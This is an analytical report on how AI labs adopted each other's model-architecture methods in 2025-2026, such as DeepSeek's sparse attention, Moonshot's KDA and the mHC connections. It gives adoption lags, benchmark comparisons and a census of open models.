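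Z.ai reports that the DSA version matched the MLA version on one of four retrieval and question-answering tests with inputs of 128,000 tokens, and beat it on two. On the fourth, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the DSA version scored 63.0 and the MLA version 66.3. The two versions tied when the team fine-tuned both on the same examples.

Z.ai also tested alternatives. In GLM-9B, an older model with full attention in all 40 layers, it switched half the layers to attention that takes less computation and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. Two of the alternatives included Z.ai's own changes. In one, it used a search to choose which layers should have sliding windows. The other, SimpleGDN, was a simplified version of Gated DeltaNet that could reuse more of the original model's parameters. The table gives scores on RULER's retrieval tasks and on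 RepoQA, which tests whether a model can find code in a large project.

| Attention in GLM-9B | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | RepoQA, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 85.35 | 75.28 | 65.83 |
| Sliding windows in alternate layers | 65.94 | 44.93 | 39.33 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by search | 83.72 | 69.59 | 51.17 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.76 | 64.00 | 56.17 |
| SimpleGDN | 81.76 | 67.03 | 58.50 |

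All the alternatives lost accuracy. The team applied DSA to every layer of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. After the warm-up alone, its RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the score was only 0.35 points below the original.

Z.ai overstates the case when it calls DSA "lossless by construction", because the indexer can miss a token that matters. The experiments used different base models, so they do not compare DSA directly with the other designs. They do show that Z.ai chose a competitor's method over alternatives it had developed itself.

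*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar decision about Moonshot's linear attention, KDA. Its developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02, and mathematics scores rose by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. They then adopted KDA and, like Moonshot, use three KDA layers for every full-attention layer.

### Three borrowed parts in one model

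GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA, DSA and a wider path between layers known as mHC, but the evidence for each part differs. On its page for the model, Z.ai states that GLM-5.3-Flash "adopts" mHC. It describes the attention layers only as "linear" and "sparse", without naming KDA or DSA.

According to Li, the model's configuration file labels the linear layers KDA and the sparse ones "KPool-DSA". These names come from the developer, so they are nearly as good as an acknowledgment in a report. Raschka reads the design the same way and compares its layout to Kimi Linear's. The evidence for borrowing is therefore strong for both methods. Z.ai also adapted DSA by adding IndexPool.

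mHC stands for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a single running vector per token, whereas mHC keeps several such vectors and mixes them with a learned matrix. That matrix has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns adds up to one, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal.

Without the limit, mixing that amplified the signal by 10% at each layer would make it about 335 times as strong after 61 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the idea of several running vectors to Hyper-Connections, earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, and reports that training with the unconstrained version was frequently unstable. DeepSeek's method was thus already an adaptation when Z.ai took it up. Raschka finds four parallel vectors in GLM-5.3-Flash and likens the design to that of DeepSeek-V4. Other developers have changed the method again. *Motif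 3* (2026), the report on a 314-billion-parameter model, lists "modified" mHC among the model's components.

In the model card for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot calls the 24 layers that replaced full attention "gated DSA", which establishes the borrowing without relying on technical resemblance. K3.1 Pro is another adaptation, because Moonshot fitted DeepSeek's selection into its own gated layers. The limit of 2,048 positions per token also matches DeepSeek's, but adds little to the evidence from the model card.

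### Exchange between DeepSeek and Moonshot

Moonshot had been using DeepSeek's methods for some time before K3.1 Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's report, traces K3's MLA layers to DeepSeek-V2. It also traces two other features of K3 to DeepSeek: the division between experts that every token uses and experts that a router chooses, and a method for spreading work evenly among the experts.

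Moonshot changed the last of these. DeepSeek-V3 raises or lowers each expert's chance of selection by a fixed step when the load is uneven. K3 instead calculates the adjustment from the distribution of each expert's scores across tokens. According to the commentary, this reacts faster when the load changes, which could be important with 896 experts.

The clearest example of a transfer in the other direction is Muon, an optimizer, which is an algorithm that calculates how to change a model's parameters after each training step. Muon makes the update to each weight matrix roughly equal in strength in all directions, so that a few directions do not account for most of it.

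Moonshot adapted the Muon optimizer but did not invent it. DeepSeek credits Muon to Jordan and colleagues (2024) and to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. Machine Heart's *How DeepSeek and Kimi's Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China's AI Landscape* recounts that the second paper came from Moonshot and showed that Muon worked for larger language models. Moonshot then trained the trillion-parameter *Kimi K2* (2025) with a modified version and reported no sudden jumps in the loss over 15.5 trillion tokens. This evidence was probably as valuable to other labs as the algorithm, because an optimizer that fails halfway through a large training run can waste a great deal of compute.

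DeepSeek's report specifies what it took from Liu and colleagues. It uses their weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and their rescaling of updates, which lets it reuse settings from the older AdamW optimizer. It changed the calculation that evens out the strengths. Each round of this calculation replaces a strength s with

a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

DeepSeek runs eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. These coefficients quickly raise small strengths, but they turn a strength of exactly 1 into 0.70. DeepSeek then adds two rounds with 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which leave 1 unchanged and bring nearby values closer to it. A strength of 0.70 becomes 0.97 after the first of these rounds and almost exactly 1 after the second. DeepSeek adapted an existing method here, and it is clear from the record what it copied and what it changed.

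Moonshot, DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team all adopted the Muon optimizer, but each uses its own method to keep attention scores from growing out of control during training. Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip for Kimi K2. DeepSeek normalizes the queries and cache entries instead, and says it therefore does not need QK-Clip. The GLM-5 team applies Muon separately to the part of a matrix that belongs to each head, and found that the scores stayed stable without clipping.

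Z.ai's solution may have spread as well. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (Diogenes, 2026) lists "Per-Head Muon" among the features of K3, which came out after GLM-5. The name suggests the same division by head. But this resemblance doesn't establish that the method spread, because engineers who see one head disturb the others could easily think of treating them separately.

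### Common ancestors and parallel work

The linear layers in Qwen and Kimi models have very similar equations because they share a common origin. SemiAnalysis traces Kimi's KDA back to Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models. Neither company had to learn the delta rule from the other. Their shared 3:1 ratio of linear to full attention layers is also weak evidence of copying, because experiments with different ratios tend to favour that range.

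It can be hard to tell whether a lab took a technique from earlier work or from a more recent user. DeepSeek-V4, for example, adds a learned term to the softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to the text as a whole. DeepSeek cites both a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues and OpenAI, which used the technique in 2025. The citations show that DeepSeek knew of both, but not which led it to adopt the technique.

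The strongest case for independent invention is a pair of papers from February 2025, DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* and Moonshot's paper on Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA). MoBA divides the earlier text into blocks and represents each one by the average of its keys. It compares the current token's query with these averages and attends only to the blocks that match best. DeepSeek's design also selects blocks, but it summarizes text with a small network instead of an average and adds two other attention branches.

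Machine Heart describes the two papers as simultaneous. Neither team had time to read the other's paper, build a competing method, train models with it and write up the results. This rules out copying from the published papers, but not informal contact between researchers. Both teams could draw on years of work on sparse attention, so they separately invented a particular kind of block selection, not the general idea of reading only part of a text.

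Machine Heart presents these near-coincidences as "coordinated progress" but offers no evidence that the companies planned their releases together. Competitors who follow the same research will sometimes publish at the same time. The English version of the article also wrongly expands MLA as "Multi-Level Attention" and dates it to DeepSeek-V3 instead of V2, so it is a poor guide to technical history.

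DeepSeek and Moonshot also both changed the residual connections between layers. DeepSeek's mHC widens this path, while the Attention Residuals in Moonshot's K3 let a layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers, with learned weights. Both methods address the same weakness in deep models, but their mechanisms have so little in common that copying is unlikely.

### The harder cases: MiniMax, Qwen and NVIDIA

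MiniMax Sparse Attention and Qwen Sparse Attention are harder to classify as copying, adaptation or independent invention. Both appeared in 2026, after DeepSeek had released DSA with weights and code, so the teams almost certainly knew of it. Li describes MiniMax's method as the company's own development. Like DSA, it has an indexer, but it selects blocks, as Native Sparse Attention and MoBA do. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention also scores blocks, and it replaces the full-attention layer in a layout that earlier Qwen models used.

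The most plausible explanation is that both companies adapted published ideas about selection. But we can't determine whether DeepSeek was the source from the features their designs share with DSA, since older methods had some of the same features. Citations in the companies' reports could show which work the teams knew and acknowledged. Showing that a method depended on DeepSeek's would require further evidence, such as code, an account of how the team chose its design, or early experiments with DSA itself. Without such evidence, it would be a mistake to count either design as an adoption of DSA, although both clearly belong to the same family.

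A similar question arises about the experts in Kimi K3 and an American company, NVIDIA. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that NVIDIA uses in the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family. A LatentMoE layer compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts and expands their combined output afterwards. This reduces both the traffic between chips and the parameters in each expert, which leaves room for more experts. If the compressed vector is a quarter of the original length, for example, the layer can have four times as many experts and use four times as many for each token, with about the same traffic and total number of parameters.

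According to NVIDIA's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, the router still chooses experts from the uncompressed vector, so it loses no information to the compression. In NVIDIA's test of its own design, Elango and colleagues report better accuracy for the same amount of computation in models of up to 95 billion parameters.

Six months after that paper, Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 described a "Stable LatentMoE" that uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. Raschka calls it essentially the same as the LatentMoE in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot added normalization, an activation function that limits large values and its own method of balancing the experts. The shared name makes independent invention unlikely, because "LatentMoE" is less generic than "sparse attention" and "Stable" suggests that Moonshot was improving an existing design.

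The design and the name suggest that Moonshot probably adapted LatentMoE from NVIDIA, but it is less clear whether Moonshot credits NVIDIA. The commentary on the K3 report credits DeepSeek for the division between shared and routed experts but does not mention NVIDIA as a source of LatentMoE. This omission is weak evidence about the report itself.

NVIDIA had itself borrowed from DeepSeek. Elango and colleagues used the architecture and training settings of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for their smaller experiments, and DeepSeek's method of balancing experts for a larger model. DeepSeek's work therefore helped NVIDIA test a design that Moonshot then appears to have adopted, so methods seem to have moved in both directions between Chinese and American labs.

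### Who first combined sparse and linear attention

MiniCPM-SALA combined sparse and linear attention about half a year before GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai calls the "first open-source frontier model" to do so. Li reports that MiniCPM-SALA, released in February 2026, mixed sparse attention with Lightning Attention, the kind of linear attention in MiniMax-01.

The claim can therefore hold only for "frontier" models. MiniCPM is a family of small models, and few people would group it with the largest systems. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, performs nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on several coding and agent tests. But "frontier" has no agreed threshold, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Li dates to August, also combines the two kinds of attention. Z.ai's model is the first frontier model to do so only if it was released before Alibaba's or if Alibaba's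 doesn't count as frontier.

MiniCPM-SALA came before Z.ai's design but was not necessarily its source. Z.ai used KDA instead of Lightning Attention, and its sparse layers continue the DSA line it had used since GLM-5. At most, Z.ai could have taken from MiniCPM the idea of combining linear and sparse attention. It could equally have reached that idea by asking which layers of a linear hybrid still used the most computation on long inputs.

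## How widely and how quickly the techniques were adopted

Release dates show roughly how long a method took to reach other developers, but they don't prove that anyone copied it. The table gives the adoption lag for four methods, measured from first publication to the earliest model in Raschka's gallery by another developer to use it. The 2026 release dates are Raschka's.

| Method | First published | First release by another developer in the gallery | Adoption lag |
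|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024, with DeepSeek-V2 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | About 14 months |
| DSA | 29 September 2025, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GLM-5 (Z.ai), 11 February 2026 | 135 days |
| KDA | October 2025, in *Kimi Linear* | Solar Open 2 (Upstage, South Korea), 22 July 2026 | About 9 months |
| mHC | End of December 2025, in a paper by DeepSeek | Motif 3 Beta (Motif Technologies, South Korea), 21 July 2026 | About 200 days |

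The lag for MLA is shorter if small models are counted. MiniCPM3-4B, a Chinese model that the gallery omits, used MLA in September 2024, four months after DeepSeek-V2.

The lag for mHC depends on whether it is measured from the paper or from the release of DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek's first model with mHC. DeepSeek-V4 came out on 24 April 2026, 88 days before Motif 3 Beta. That is very little time to design and train a large model, so Motif more likely worked from the paper. If Motif's modified version of mHC does not count, the first model in the gallery with mHC from a developer other than DeepSeek is GLM-5.3-Flash, released about 240 days after the paper.

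Upstage also adopted KDA early. It released Solar Open 2 five days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so it must have learned the method from the older and much smaller Kimi Linear. Two more developers followed within five weeks, releasing Ling 3.0 Flash on 4 August and GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August. Moonshot uses three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, while Ling 3.0 Flash uses five and its successor uses seven.

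### One fast adopter of DSA, then a cluster

Z.ai's 135 days were exceptional. The table lists the first DSA model from each of six developers other than DeepSeek.

| Model | Release | Days after DSA | Layers that use DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 11 February 2026 | 135 | All 78 |
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 28 August 2026 | 333 | All 78 |
| Naive-N0.5-Flash | 27 September 2026 | 363 | 9 of 48 |
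| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 29 October 2026 | 395 | All 72 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 401 | 24 of 93 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash (Baidu) | 5 November 2026 | 402 | 6 of 43 |

A seventh developer, the Russian bank Sber, had adopted DSA by 2 December with GigaChat 4, at most 429 days after DSA appeared. The median time to adoption for the seven is therefore 395 days, or about 13 months. Even this figure overstates the speed of adoption, because it excludes every developer that had not adopted DSA by December.

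For more than six months after GLM-5, Z.ai was the only developer in the gallery other than DeepSeek to use DSA. Then five others released models with it within ten weeks. Several also adopted techniques beyond DSA's indexer. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses two of DeepSeek's newer methods, adding mHC and applying DeepSeek-V4's Heavily Compressed Attention in the 37 layers that don't use DSA. Hy4-preview and Mistral Large 4 share selections between layers, as GLM-5.2 had done since June.

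Developers other than the original one can also add a method to a model family. For example, Naive-N0.5-Flash is based on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 but uses DSA in the layers that had full attention. Xiaomi kept full attention in those layers in its own MiMo-V2.6 models, released six days before Naive-N0.5-Flash.

### Why a release date is a poor guide to the decision

After reading about a method, a lab may test it on small models, write software for it, train the full model and carry out post-training before release. Outsiders usually see only the release, so the lag they measure includes both the time the lab took to decide to use the method and the time the later work took.

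*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch over roughly two months before previewing it on 6 October. The company then trained it for three more weeks before releasing the weights, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Mistral settled the attention design before training began, it had chosen DSA by early August, and possibly much earlier. Early August was about 310 days after DSA was published, whereas the weights were released 395 days after.

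Developers can also add DSA late in a model's development. Z.ai added it to GLM-5 after most of the training, so the decision may have come a few weeks or a few months before the release. Moonshot likewise made K3.1 Pro by converting a finished model. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, by which time DSA's weights and code had been public for 290 days. Moonshot left DSA out of K3, then released a version with DSA 100 days after K3's weights. Most of Moonshot's 401-day lag therefore passed before K3 came out, so it is a poor measure of how long the conversion took. Moonshot may have tried DSA earlier and rejected it, or had other priorities.

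A developer's previous models can narrow the range a little. Tencent's Hy3-preview, released on 23 April 2026, used grouped-query attention in every layer. Hy4-preview followed 127 days later with MLA, DSA and shared selections, but Tencent could have started work on Hy4 well before Hy3-preview came out.

The dates are also uncertain, partly because a launch, a preview and a release of weights are different events. DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro in April and made the final version generally available in August, 111 days later. Raschka and SemiAnalysis agree on the date of GLM-5, but Raschka dates MiniMax M3 to 13 June and SemiAnalysis to 1 June. For MiniMax M3.1-Flash, Raschka's date is four days earlier than SemiAnalysis's. A difference of a few days between two adoption lags, such as Moonshot's 401 days and Baidu's 402, is therefore not meaningful.

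### A rough census of open models

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the gallery's models by type of attention, which gives an idea of how common each method is. The table compares a copy from 3 September 2026 with one from 2 December.

| | 3 September | 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 101 | 138 |
| Grouped-query attention | 65 | 96 |
| MLA | 24 | 36 |
| Learned selection of any kind | 10 | 22 |
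| Developers with learned selection | 5 | 12 |

The figures for grouped-query attention may not be fully comparable, because the December category includes close relatives such as multi-query attention. The December total for learned selection is 22 models, including 14 with DSA, four with DeepSeek's compressed variants, two with MiniMax's method and one each with the methods of Meituan, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up StepFun. These counts add up to 23 because ERNIE 5.5 Flash falls into two of the groups.

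In September, all five developers with learned selection were Chinese: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax. By December there were twelve, including at least two from outside China, Mistral (French) and Sber (Russian). Both had used MLA before they adopted DSA.

MLA had already spread more widely. Sarvam in India used it in a 105-billion-parameter model released in March 2026, but kept grouped-query attention in a smaller model released the same day. Motif in South Korea uses a variant, and the American chip company AMD uses MLA with an added gate in Instella-MoE. The model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, Sber's earlier model, also lists MLA.

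Learned selection appears in 22 of the 138 models overall, but it is more common among new large models. Many of the other entries are small, and some are older than DSA. Of the 26 models with at least 200 billion parameters that Raschka dates to January through August 2026, eight use learned selection, and they come from four developers. From September to 23 November, ten of 18 models that size use it, each from a different developer. None of the 11 smaller models from those later months uses it. This pattern would make sense if long inputs and high serving costs persuade developers to adopt the method, since large models used as agents have both.

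But several developers of very large models still did not use learned selection. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, both combine sliding windows with grouped-query attention over the whole text. The gallery lists no model with learned selection from either company.

These counts come from a curated list. Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that he built it in March 2026 from architectures he had already covered and some important ones he had missed. It had 45 entries then. Models with unusual designs probably interest him more than standard ones, which would inflate the share of new methods.

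Several entries can also reflect one decision to adopt a method. Z.ai and Tencent account for eight of the 14 DSA models. GLM-5.1, for example, has the same architecture as GLM-5 and differs mainly in its post-training, so it adds a model but not an adopter. The table's last row counts developers instead, but that count still depends on how Raschka classifies methods. He lists Meituan's design separately from DSA, although it also applies an indexer to MLA and selects 2,048 tokens. Counting it as DSA would raise the number of outside adopters from seven to eight.

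The gallery's largest gap is closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architecture of their main models, and either could have adopted DSA before Z.ai did without anyone outside knowing, so the count may understate how widely and how quickly the methods spread. The gallery also cannot show trials that a lab abandoned. Outsiders know about Z.ai's experiments with sliding windows and Gated DeltaNet only because the company reported them, and a lab that tested DSA and found it worse would have had little reason to publish the result. Unreported rejections would make the methods look more successful than they were.

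### Reuse of weights and code

Two larger studies measure other kinds of reuse. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses metadata from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to trace which models derive from which. Its network has 685,139 models, most of them fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered versions of someone else's weights. Even a network this large may contain almost no evidence about how techniques spread. GLM-5, for example, would have no link to DeepSeek in it, because Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method but trained its own weights.

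*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) comes closer to measuring adoption because it examines code in Hugging Face's transformers library, which contains reference code for many published architectures. Türkoğlu checked three core blocks in each architecture: attention, the feed-forward network and the layer that joins them. Of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, 39 reused at least two of these blocks from another model, compared with two of 15 in 2023. Across all years, 80 reused blocks came from Meta's Llama and 13 from DeepSeek-V3, the second most common source.

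Part of the increase comes from a change around 2024, when the library's maintainers began to define new models as edits of existing ones and borrowing a block became the normal way to add a model. Türkoğlu does not try to separate this effect from real changes in design. The measure also counts an architecture as reuse if it takes two blocks from Llama, even if its attention is entirely new. It may miss an architecture whose team read the DSA paper and wrote all its own code. The 81% for 2025 therefore measures how often new code builds on old code, not the share of models with copied designs.

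Llama's lead over DeepSeek needs the same caution, because Llama's code has served as a template since 2023 and many of its parts came from earlier papers by other groups. DeepSeek-V3's 13 blocks are more relevant to the spread of Chinese methods, but these may be blocks other than attention.

### Adoption as evidence that a method works

Türkoğlu also asked whether developers test the parts they present as new. In a random sample of 40 technical reports, 28 made a total of 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 of the claims came with a controlled comparison, in which the developer trained models with and without the new part at the same size and on the same data. Another 20 came with a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 came with no comparison.

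The sample included several reports on the models discussed here. The DeepSeek-V3 report had controlled tests for two of its three claims, and *Kimi Linear* had them for one of its two. The DeepSeek-V4 report offered no comparison for any of its three claims. DeepSeek may still have run such tests privately or published them in separate papers.

Two language models read the reports and classified the claims, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that every quotation was in the report, but no person has checked the classifications. The third model alone decided seven of the 19 cases counted as controlled. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but only very large errors would turn 19 of 73 into a majority.

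Türkoğlu points to earlier experiments by Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the standard design in one shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance. A technique can spread because it appears in a successful model, even if the success had other causes. Given these results, the twelve developers in the census that use learned selection are not twelve independent confirmations that it works. Z.ai and MiniMax published comparisons with full attention before using their methods in large models, and those tests are better evidence than the number of models that later adopted the methods.

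## What a lab needs in order to copy, and why some held back

DeepSeek published the report, weights and code for V3.2-Exp on the day it released the model, but the median outside adopter in the gallery still took about 13 months. Labs have other priorities, which outsiders rarely see, and using a published method also takes a lot of work. Some labs also had technical reasons for choosing something else. MiniMax replaced a linear hybrid with full attention before it turned to sparse attention, and Xiaomi has stayed with sliding windows.

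### What the originators released and what they left to others

DeepSeek's report on DSA gives the scoring formula, both training stages, the learning rates and the number of tokens. That was enough for Z.ai to follow the same procedure. The report includes little about what DeepSeek tried and dropped, so a lab copying the method learns one procedure that worked but not how far it can safely change it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain that reports from teams such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi rarely document which ideas failed and why. Their paper, *ArchSpace*, proposes a public record of experiments on model design. Only one of the 40 technical reports in Türkoğlu's sample disclosed all three of the data mixture, the number of tokens and the compute.

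Z.ai had to depart from DeepSeek's published design before it reached the indexer. DeepSeek's version of DSA selects among MLA's latent vectors, so a lab that wants to use it as published needs MLA first. According to *GLM-5*, MLA did worse than grouped-query attention when Z.ai trained both with its version of the Muon optimizer. MLA scored 48.9 on BBH, a reasoning test, and grouped-query attention scored 53.3. On HumanEval, a programming test, the scores were 33.5 and 38.5. Applying Muon to each head separately raised MLA's scores to 51.8 and 36.7. Z.ai describes this as matching grouped-query attention, though MLA was still behind on both tests. The problem came from combining DeepSeek's attention with Z.ai's training method, so DeepSeek's report could not have covered it.

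The next requirement is fast kernels, the low-level routines that run a model's operations on a particular kind of chip. Without them, the time spent sorting scores and fetching scattered data can cancel the saving in arithmetic. DeepSeek released kernels for the indexer and for sparse attention on NVIDIA chips, along with slower versions that are easier to read. With *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot published its KDA kernel for linear attention and an implementation for vLLM. A lab that uses the same chips and similar dimensions can probably use most of this code as it is. Z.ai could not, because it wanted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms at launch, including Huawei's, and had to optimise its kernels for them.

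A lab also needs software that can serve the model efficiently. Both vLLM and SGLang could run V3.2-Exp on its release day, but such support may not mean that a model runs efficiently. *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, announced support for Xiaomi's first large model with sliding windows, but its prefill benchmark ran with the reuse of cached text switched off. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* explains that no mainstream open-source system fully supported such windows at the time, and that SGLang still kept all the old cache entries.

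Xiaomi rebuilt the cache with one memory pool for the full-attention layers and another for the window layers. It then had to change the rule for reusing entries from earlier requests. Suppose a new request begins with the same 10,000 tokens as an earlier one. The full-attention layers can reuse all their entries for those tokens, but a layer with a 128-token window needs the entries for the last 128, which the server may have deleted. If the server resumed without them, the layer would read invalid data. Xiaomi's system therefore reuses the shared text only up to a point where the window entries still exist.

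The memory this work freed let Xiaomi spread the model's experts over half as many chips during prefill, which the company says improved overall performance by about 40%. It adds that the mainstream systems have since adopted similar designs, so the next lab to use windows can skip much of this work. Later adopters of DSA can likewise use the separate indexer cache that vLLM's developers built for it. This may partly explain why several labs released DSA models so close together in the autumn of 2026, though none of them has said so.

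Experienced staff can supply some of the knowledge that reports leave out. Zhong Yiran, a researcher, brought linear attention to MiniMax. According to Li, he had worked on the method since 2021 and was looking for a company willing to try it in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. He had approached others before MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, agreed in late 2023. By his own recollection, as told to a journalist, Zhong put the chance of success at almost 99% and guessed that Yan put it at about half, and the project would use more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

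Staff have also moved from DeepSeek to rivals. Chinese media have reported that Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek-V2, joined Xiaomi and led its MiMo team. She would have known MLA well, yet the MiMo models use neither MLA nor DSA. Hiring someone who understands a method helps a company adopt it, but also helps the company judge when another design would suit it better. Press reports of such moves cannot show what knowledge a person brought or whether the new employer used it.

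### The cost of converting and the cost of choosing

Converting GLM-5 to DSA was cheap. The two training stages together used about 23 billion tokens, or about 0.08% of the model's training corpus.

Choosing a method took more computation than applying it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training runs for the four alternatives that Z.ai tested on GLM-9B took about seven times as much arithmetic as converting GLM-5, not counting the test of DSA on GLM-4.7-Flash. A lab that trusted Z.ai's published results could skip most of these runs, so each careful adopter reduces the computation the next one needs.

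Z.ai also tested the sliding-window versions before any extra training, which shows how much each change disrupted the model. The RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.28 to 6.51 with windows of 4,096 tokens in alternate layers, and to 53.95 with windows only in layers chosen by a search. GLM-4.7-Flash, a different base model, lost only about eight points after the DSA warm-up alone. A window cuts a layer off from all older text, while even a mediocre indexer still selects some of the tokens that the layer used to read.

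One of the alternatives, Z.ai's simplified linear attention, beat full attention on a test of learning from many examples in the prompt, scoring 81.84 to 77.36 at 128,000 tokens. The alternatives' losses were largest on tasks that required finding exact details, such as RULER and searches through a large code project. A developer that cares less about such tasks could reasonably have made a different choice based on the same results.

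### MiniMax leaves full attention, returns and leaves again

MiniMax's experience with efficient attention was less reassuring. MiniMax-01 used seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and this hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks in common use during its development. Sun, who led the pre-training of the model that followed, MiniMax-M2, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning at a larger scale.

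Multi-hop reasoning means chaining several pieces of information. For example, a model may read on page 3 of a report that Ana works in Ben's office and on page 90 that Ben's office is in Lyon. To say which city Ana works in, the model has to find the first sentence and then use it to search for the location of Ben's office. A linear layer may already have blurred that location, because nothing indicated that it would be needed.

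MiniMax has published no scores for this deficit, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes it in the same general terms as Sun, so outsiders cannot tell how large it was. Two other papers offer some support. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain lookups in this way, a block with only one full-attention layer among its linear-type layers needs memory that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. The same limit applies if that one layer reads only a selected few entries, as sparse attention does. But real models stack many such blocks, so the proof does not show that they must fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of several hybrids made two-hop reasoning reliable, but it does not give the individual results.

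To address the weakness it knew about, the team developed proxy tests for multi-hop reasoning and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. Sun was worried because nobody knew whether these tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses the benchmarks had missed. Checking would have required a lot of compute, which efficient attention is meant to save.

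Software was the other reason. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and serving systems had no mature way to reuse its memory between requests. It was also unclear how to combine it with speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls these constraints of the implementation rather than inherent limits of efficient attention. vLLM now saves copies of the linear memory to resume a conversation, which supports him on at least one point. In 2025, though, MiniMax would have had to solve these problems itself.

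M2 therefore uses full attention, in its grouped-query form, in all 62 layers. MiniMax had also tried to convert the model to a mix of full attention and sliding windows, training different versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table gives results for this attempt from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), though there are no such figures for the multi-hop deficit. The last four rows show results after fine-tuning.

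| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, most common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several facts to retrieve, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, translation into English using material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-verified (repairing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
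| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| XBench-ds (searching for information) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU, or at RULER with 32,000 tokens, would have concluded that the windows did not hurt performance. But at 128,000 tokens, they lowered the score on the common-words test by 18 points. The window version also did worse on five of the seven agent tests. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that such shortcuts "crippled" multi-hop reasoning, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify. Still, the results do show a serious problem with long inputs, which was reason enough for a company building agents to reject this version.

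Sun attributes the failure to the conversion. Early in training, some attention heads learn to find earlier text by its content, wherever it is, and later training can hardly change them. MiniMax could have kept full attention for those heads but found it nearly impossible to identify them all. This explanation suggests why converting a finished model to sparse attention works better than converting it to window attention. Such a head can still find distant text if an indexer selects the right tokens, but it can't reach tokens outside a window.

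MiniMax was not judging DSA when it designed M2. Sun dates the window experiments to before August 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss, and DeepSeek did not publish DSA until the end of September. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), which announced support for M2, came out only 36 days after DSA. By then MiniMax had trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. The public learned of the failed window experiments partly by accident, because MiniMax had left the window code in the M2 release and people asked why the model did not use it.

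In June 2026, MiniMax moved away from full attention again with M3, which uses block-based sparse attention. Li attributes the change to the growth of agents. When MiniMax designed its first hybrid, a long input was usually a book or report that the model read once, rather than an agent's growing history. MiniMax says M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token with a context of a million tokens. M2 accepts at most 192,000 tokens, so MiniMax presumably calculated that figure rather than measuring it.

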